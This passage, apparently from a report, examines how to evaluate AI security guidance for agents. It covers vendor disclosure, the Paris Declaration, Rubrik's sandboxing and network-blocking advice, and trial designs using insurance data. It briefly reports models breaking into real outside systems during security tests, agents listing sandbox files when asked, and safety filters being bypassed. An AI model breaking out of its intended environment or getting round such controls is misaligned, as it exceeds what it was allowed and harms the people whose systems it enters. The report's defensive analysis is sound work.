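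The furniture shop can't judge from the results for coding and browsing how the model handles hostile email. Vendors could publish tests for the most common kinds of agent, with the model version, the date, what the attacker knew about the safeguards, and what counted as success. They should also make corrections easy to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log for this purpose.

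### Disclosing incidents and the Paris Call

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic explained the cause and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

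These were not attacks on an AI system, so they fall outside AI security as defined here. But a similar account would be useful after a successful prompt injection against a product. Customers would also need the affected versions and dates, the signs to look for in their own logs, and the setting to change.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes promises on testing and incidents. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, supporting evaluation by independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and providing mechanisms for shutting down models within their control.

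The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories make a general commitment to share information and give early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing timely information about serious incidents. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines, and a developer could argue that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model.

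It also says little about ordinary customers. The alerts it describes would pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between AI companies. A customer such as a furniture shop would hear about a dangerous weakness only if somebody passed the warning on.

Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration could still lead to better evidence, because the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository. Customers could then compare models, if the results cover attacks on agents as well as the dangers of the models.

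### Judging Rubrik's advice by its own standard

Rubrik Zero Labs introduced its own recommendations, which it calls "quick wins", by citing its survey finding that industry advice is too theoretical. Much of Rubrik's advice is more specific than what standards bodies publish, but its report contains little evidence of how well the advice works.

| Recommendation | Specific and vendor-neutral? | Evidence of effect in the report |
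|---|---|---|
| Run agents in short-lived containers | Yes, with settings for files and system calls | Audits of two products, without attempts to break out |
| Block internal network addresses | Yes, with the exact address of the main target | No test, but a clear mechanism |
| Apply least privilege | Neutral, and specific mainly for databases | None |
| Add a guardrail model | Partly, with an Nvidia product as the example | None |
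| Log the agent's actions | Yes, with a sample record format | None |

An engineer could start the same day on Rubrik's advice about containers, which are closed-off spaces in which software runs. Rubrik recommends deleting a container after use, keeping temporary files in memory and never giving the agent access to the host machine's sensitive folders.

In audits, Rubrik got Google's Gemini to list folders and display system files from the environment where it runs code, and got ChatGPT to list its installed software packages. Rubrik did not consider either finding a serious risk, because both companies use short-lived containers. The auditors did not try to bypass documented security controls, so the audits show that an agent will explore its environment when asked, but not whether a container would stop a determined attacker.

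Blocking internal addresses is the best of the five recommendations. A machine in the cloud can often request its own credentials from an internal address. If an attacker gets an agent to visit that address, the attacker can steal the credentials. Blocking the address prevents this however the attacker words the instructions, and an engineer can test the block with one command.

Rubrik also recommends blocking all private network addresses, but the report does not explain how to handle exceptions. For example, an agent that looks up orders in an internal database must be able to reach it.

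Rubrik's advice on least privilege is sound and doesn't name a product. Rubrik recommends restricted, read-only access for databases, but customers still have to work out the necessary permissions for other tools, as they would with ETSI's standard.

The evidence is weakest for the guardrail model, a small model that checks traffic before it reaches the main one. Rubrik writes that a guardrail model can "detect and block" attacks but gives no success rate or false-alarm rate. It also warns that a control which blocks an attack 99 times may fail on the hundredth. Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the comparable filters they tested.

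Rubrik also contradicts one of its findings. After its ChatGPT audit, it concluded that technical restrictions work and controls written into the prompt do not. It then recommended instructing the model to refuse requests for its configuration. This instruction is harmless as an extra layer, but by Rubrik's own reasoning nobody should rely on it.

Logs rarely stop attacks, so it would be fairer to test whether an investigator could use them to reconstruct a staged incident than to count the attacks they prevent. Rubrik does not report such a test.

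Rubrik's commercial interest is easiest to see in the topics it chose to emphasise. It sells recovery software, and in its survey it asked about recovery times and an "undo" button. The summary calls for "dynamic, phased recovery", but the recommendations chapter has no section on recovery. Readers who learn that they have a problem but get no steps for solving it may well turn to Rubrik.

For the furniture shop, limiting what the agent can send matters more than being able to undo its actions, because restoring deleted files is much easier than recalling an email that contained another customer's data. Recovery still matters, since an agent can delete thousands of files in a few minutes.

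Vendors can reply that they see deployments that standards bodies do not. A cloud provider can observe attacks on its own services, and Rubrik lists data from its customers' systems among its sources. Independent researchers often lack such access. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, 64% of the attack and measurement studies included a service in real use, compared with 30% of the defence studies. Vendors run those services and could test defences on them.

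That experience is a good reason to take vendors' advice seriously, but outsiders can check the advice only if vendors publish what they see. Rubrik's report gives no figures from customers' systems on how often a recommended control stopped an attack or blocked legitimate work.

Vendors can measure the side effects of their defenses, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues report that an improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, a filter on the furniture shop's 400 daily emails would cause one or two extra refusals a day, and the shop could decide in advance whether that was acceptable.

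## Measuring whether guidance works

Suppose a publisher rewrites its advice on email agents and adds a gateway design, a set of forbidden requests and a pass mark. The publisher could test the new version by measuring whether readers understand it, whether they can act on it, whether the control is in place some months later, and whether losses fall.

Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next. A manager at the furniture shop might understand "limit the agent's permissions" but never find the setting. Another might set the limit correctly, and a colleague might remove it three months later to fix an urgent problem. Even a limit that stays in place for years might not prevent a loss if attackers use another route.

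Testing only whether readers understand guidance can overstate its effect, because some readers drop out at each later step. If 80% of readers understand the advice, 60% of those can carry it out, and half of those still have the control a year later, then 24% of all readers end up with the control (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). If the control halves their incidents, incidents among all readers fall by 12%.

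### The few studies of AI security guidance

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI security guidance reduces losses. A few small studies cover the earlier steps.

The most complete evaluation concerns ordinary users. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) wrote plain-language advice for people who run OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and run commands on its user's computer. They also built an add-on that scans the installation for weaknesses, gives the agent safety rules and displays repair instructions. Ten volunteers without a technical background ran the scan, made repairs and scanned again.

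All ten volunteers fixed something, and six finished the repairs. Those six were among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the instructions. The other three said they were confused. If understanding made no difference, a split this sharp would occur about 3% of the time. But the volunteers described their understanding after the task, and some may have called the instructions confusing because they had failed.

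The volunteers' average rating of their own security knowledge and attitudes rose from 3.29 to 3.61 out of 5, but their rating of their risk awareness fell from 3.80 to 3.60. Zheng and colleagues think the exercise showed people how much they didn't know. If so, a questionnaire alone could make useful guidance look harmful. The study had no control group, and the add-on that gave the instructions also scored the results. Nobody checked whether the repairs were still in place a month later.

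In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published threat-modelling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and then rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with a software tool. They said they would need templates, a short training session and a link to their ticketing system to adopt a method.

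The developers hadn't used the methods themselves, so they were rating how easy they expected the work to be. None of the three methods, including the developers' favourite, identified threats from excessive agency, the OWASP risk that matters most for the furniture shop's agent. One also missed prompt injection entirely.

A study of advice on the EU AI Act shows why it helps to ask separately whether practitioners understand guidance and whether they can feasibly follow it. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026), practitioners generally found the advice understandable and relevant. They objected most strongly to a guideline on documenting how AI had influenced a team's work. They supported the principle, but teams without an established way of recording this expected it to take too much effort.

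Most evidence on whether controls are in place comes from surveys, which don't link the controls to a particular guidance document. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found defences weaker than reported in laboratory tests, but such tests don't show whether guidance leads anyone to install a defence.

| What to measure | A good measure | Best evidence for AI security guidance |
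|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Questions about the text | Ten users' own reports |
| Ability to act | A task that somebody else marks | The same ten users' repairs, without a control group |
| Control in place | A test of the running system months later | Scans straight after the repairs |
| Losses | Incidents or claims in comparable groups | None |

### Experiments on security documentation

Researchers have run stronger tests in ordinary computer security. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the documentation developers use affects the security of their code. The researchers divided 54 people with Android programming experience, mostly students, into four groups. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer each other's questions), and a third only two books,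 while the fourth could use anything.

Participants got four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Each task had secure and insecure solutions. For example, one task was to store a user's password on the phone, and participants could put it where other apps could read it. The researchers didn't mention security in the instructions, because developers at work usually concentrate on making the code run. They marked whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

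Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give these results in a later article. The 52% for free choice is calculated from the group's size.

| Permitted source | Tasks solved | Working solutions | Secure working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 21 | 18 (85.7%) |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 35 | 18 (51.4%) |
| Books | 66% | 37 | 27 (73.0%) |
| Free choice | 52% | 29 | 19 (65.5%) |

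The group using official documentation and the group using Stack Overflow each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The documentation looks much safer if one considers only working code, because the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, compared with three from the documentation group. However, members of the documentation group more often failed to finish.

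A developer with a deadline won't accept an unfinished app. Participants who could choose their sources spent time on the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow. Accurate guidance can also lose readers if it is slow to use. The books did best on the combined measure, so security and ease of use don't have to conflict.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants attempted two security tasks with or without an AI assistant. They knew the researchers would check security, yet nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task. Most were still confident in their code, and on one task only three people without the assistant and one with it recognised that their solution was insecure. A study of AI security guidance should therefore test the finished system instead of asking participants whether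 they succeeded.

In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues assessed far more advice in less depth. They collected 1,264 documents, identified 374 separate pieces of advice for ordinary users, and recruited 1,586 members of the public and 41 security experts to judge that advice.

To measure comprehension, the researchers removed words from passages and asked people to fill them in. This takes more work than applying a readability formula, as some of them had done with 1,878 documents in *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice*, but it tests actual readers. To measure how actionable each piece of advice seemed, they asked how confident people were that they could follow it, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. Three experts then judged whether each piece of advice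 would make a typical user safer.

The results for comprehension and action differed. For example, texts about data storage were fairly readable, but people thought the advice in them was hard to carry out. Only 49 of the 374 pieces of advice got the worst rating on any of the four questions about action, so most didn't seem impractical.

The bigger problem was choosing among so much advice. The experts considered 89% of it effective and, between them, put 118 pieces among the five most important things a user should do. They could also be wrong. All three who judged the advice to change passwords only if they have been compromised called it harmful, although NIST's guidance by then supported it. Redmiles and colleagues found that their measures correlated with people's reported behaviour, but they didn't observe actual behaviour or count attacks.

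A standards body could copy this method cheaply. The researchers paid experts $1 for each piece of advice they rated. At that rate, three ratings for each of the 72 provisions in ETSI's EN 304 223 would cost $216. Even $50 per rating would be a modest expense for learning which provisions experts would put first.

### Cyber Essentials and the selection problem

Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme launched in 2014, provides some evidence about losses. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's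 *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It found that 82% of the holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

The evaluators decided not to measure the change in successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. The certified and uncertified samples were also hard to compare. Certification bodies passed the survey to their own customers, while interviewers telephoned most of the uncertified organisations. The evaluators didn't match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones, and they warned that certificate holders may be "more predisposed" to good security.

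Earlier researchers checked the controls against a random sample of 200 known vulnerabilities. Of the 137 that applied to at least one of their example companies, the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with 29%. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour explain why the controls probably stop a smaller share of real attacks. The calculation assumed that companies install updates promptly, and it used randomly chosen vulnerabilities, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities and choose the most useful ones.

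Insurance claims avoid that problem because they record actual losses. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim and that the government could "now prove" the scheme's value.

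The claims data don't prove that certification reduces claims, because organisations that seek certification may already be safer. A company whose director cares about security may get certified and also train its staff well, and the training would reduce claims even if certification had no effect.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the claim rate that certified organisations would have had without the scheme, as a share of the rate among uncertified ones. If certified organisations now claim at 8% of the uncertified rate, the scheme's own effect is

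1 − 0.08/s

| Certified organisations' claim rate without the scheme, relative to others (s) | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 8% | None |

Selection could explain the whole difference only if these organisations would have made claims at less than a twelfth of the normal rate even without the controls. That gap is so large that the controls probably prevent some losses, but the true reduction could be far below 92%.

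This kind of distortion appears in real data. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 field studies that linked security controls to incidents or losses. In one, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code on a phone) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login check doesn't help a company restore its files after an attack, so the difference more likely arises because companies that use one are better run and keep better backups.

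Selection can also make security measures look useless or harmful in simple correlations, as Woods and Böhme show in *SoK*, a paper on measuring cyber risk. A company that attracts many attackers has more reason to buy protection, and may still have more incidents than a company nobody targets. Studies of certification could have a similar bias. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* found that organisations mostly sought certification to satisfy customers or contracts. Some of those contracts involve personal data, which may attract attackers.

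The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* web page attributes the 92% to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", but the minister compared organisations with and without the certificate. In a 2023 survey cited by Pye Tait Consulting, 20% of businesses said they followed all five sets of controls, far more than held certificates. Some of the uncertified organisations may therefore have had the same protection, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

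Woods and Seymour also found that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication prevented 99% of compromises in a study of individual Microsoft accounts, but had the weakest link with insurance claims among 11 controls in a study of organisations. Some of the protection may disappear when a company exempts a few accounts. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer with a commercial interest in using insurance data to judge security.

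### Two studies for AI guidance

Random assignment solves the selection problem, because chance decides who gets the guidance. The number of participants needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected results in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real.

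The first study would compare two versions of a document, such as a general recommendation on email agents with and without a worked example. Each practitioner would get one version at random and have 90 minutes to limit the agent's permissions in a practice copy of an email system. They could use search engines and AI assistants, as they would at work. A script would then run the furniture shop's test, making its 40 forbidden requests and sending its 50 ordinary messages, and count the task as complete only if the system handled all of them correctly.

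If the publisher expects 40% of people to succeed with the old version and 60% with the new one, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 95 people per group. A large standards body or vendor could recruit the 190 people needed for both groups.

The publisher should invite more people than that, because some won't finish. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, received 406 survey responses but excluded 148 because the respondents had rated nothing or answered implausibly fast. At the same rate of loss, the publisher would need to start with about 150 people per group. It would need even more if many came from the same companies, since colleagues tend to get similar results.

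The publisher could ask a few questions about the text before the task, to separate people who misunderstood the document from those who understood it but couldn't find the setting. If participants' employers agreed, running the script again on their real systems six months later would show whether the control was in place.

The second study would measure losses and need to be much larger. If 5% of organisations have an AI security incident each year and guidance reduces this to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 organisations in each group. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure.

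| Yearly incidents without and with the guidance | Reduction | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.4% | 92% | About 190 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 50% | About 900 |
| 5% and 4% | 20% | About 6,700 |
| 5% and 4.4% | 12% | About 19,500 |

The first row is useful for judging Cyber Essentials. If certification prevents 92% of claims, and 5% of uncertified organisations claim each year, a trial with roughly 200 organisations per group would probably detect the effect. The government could offer to pay for certification at randomly chosen organisations and compare their claims with those of the rest. The trial would need to be larger if many organisations declined the offer.

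The last row is the example in which only 24% of readers end up with a control that halves their incidents. A document alone is more likely to have an effect of this size than a certification scheme that checks the result.

Recruiting 13,400 organisations one by one isn't realistic. Pye Tait Consulting called 8,845 organisations to get 491 telephone interviews about Cyber Essentials. At that rate, a researcher would have to call about 240,000. A study of losses therefore needs pooled data from insurers or regulators, who already deal with many organisations.

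An insurer could send an improved guide, with an hour of help, to a random half of its policyholders this year and to the rest next year. It would then compare the two halves' claims, including those of policyholders who never opened the guide. Counting only those who used the guide would bring back the selection problem.

### What incident reports would have to record

Insurance data can help measure whether guidance works only if policies cover attacks on AI and insurers record those attacks in their claims data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts cover for AI threats into explicit cover, exclusions, and "silent" cases, where the policy doesn't mention the threat. An excluded attack may never produce a claim. If the policy is silent and a hidden instruction makes an AI agent send money to a fraudster, the insurer might pay the claim but record it as ordinary fraud.

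To compare guidance, an incident report would need at least these details:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and its version, and the agent's tools and permissions | Results for one system may not apply to another |
| The attack technique and the attacker's access | Guidance can only be expected to stop the attacks it covers |
| The controls in place and their settings that day | "Has a filter: yes" hides most of the differences |
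| The guidance followed, its edition and the date of adoption | Otherwise nobody can link the outcome to a document |
| The loss in money, records or hours of work | A prank and a major theft would count equally |
| How the organisation discovered the incident | Some organisations notice far more than others |

Some of this information will be hard to get. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies cases from the AI Incident Database by the harm, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the stages of the attack. Several entries have "N/A" for the attacker's knowledge. Public accounts often leave out such details, so a reporting form should include fields for them and be completed while the people involved still remember.

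Incident reports also aren't enough to calculate a rate, because they leave out organisations that had no incident. Suppose 12 of the 200 organisations that followed a guide report an attack, as do 30 of the 1,000 that didn't. The organisations that followed the guide reported fewer attacks, but their rate was twice as high (6% compared with 3%). To calculate such rates, insurers and regulators would have to collect the same basic details from organisations that had no incident, perhaps through policy renewals or annual returns.

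Good guidance can also increase the number of reported incidents. Suppose it reduces the share of organisations successfully attacked from 5% to 4%, but also improves logging, so the share of those attacks that organisations notice rises from 50% to 90%. The share of organisations reporting an incident would then rise from 2.5% to 3.6%, and the guidance would look harmful. Researchers can reduce this problem by also counting signs of harm that don't depend on good logs, such as missing money or complaints from customers who received somebody else's data.

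### How long a result stays valid

A study of losses might take six months to set up, a year to run and several more months to analyse. By then, the furniture shop's supplier may have replaced the model several times, and attackers will have learned new methods. Woods and Seymour excluded studies from before 2017 because threats, especially ransomware, had changed so much. AI systems change faster than most of the systems they reviewed, so a six-year-old result about an AI defence would be even harder to trust.

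Evidence that the shop's gateway prevents leaks should still hold after a model update, but evidence about a filter may not. Long studies of losses are therefore best suited to lasting measures such as limits on permissions.

Publishers can also check how well the advice itself has aged. *What Should I Do?* surveyed developers at Microsoft and Pfizer a year after its guidelines were written, asking them to rate each one. It kept all the guidelines but marked those with adoption below 70%. Because this was a survey, it doesn't show that the guidelines improved anyone's work, but a publisher could repeat the practical task after the same delay instead.

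An insurer could continue its comparison by sending each new edition of a guide to a random half of its policyholders first. It would test the current edition every year, and could combine several years of results for the recommendations that hadn't changed.
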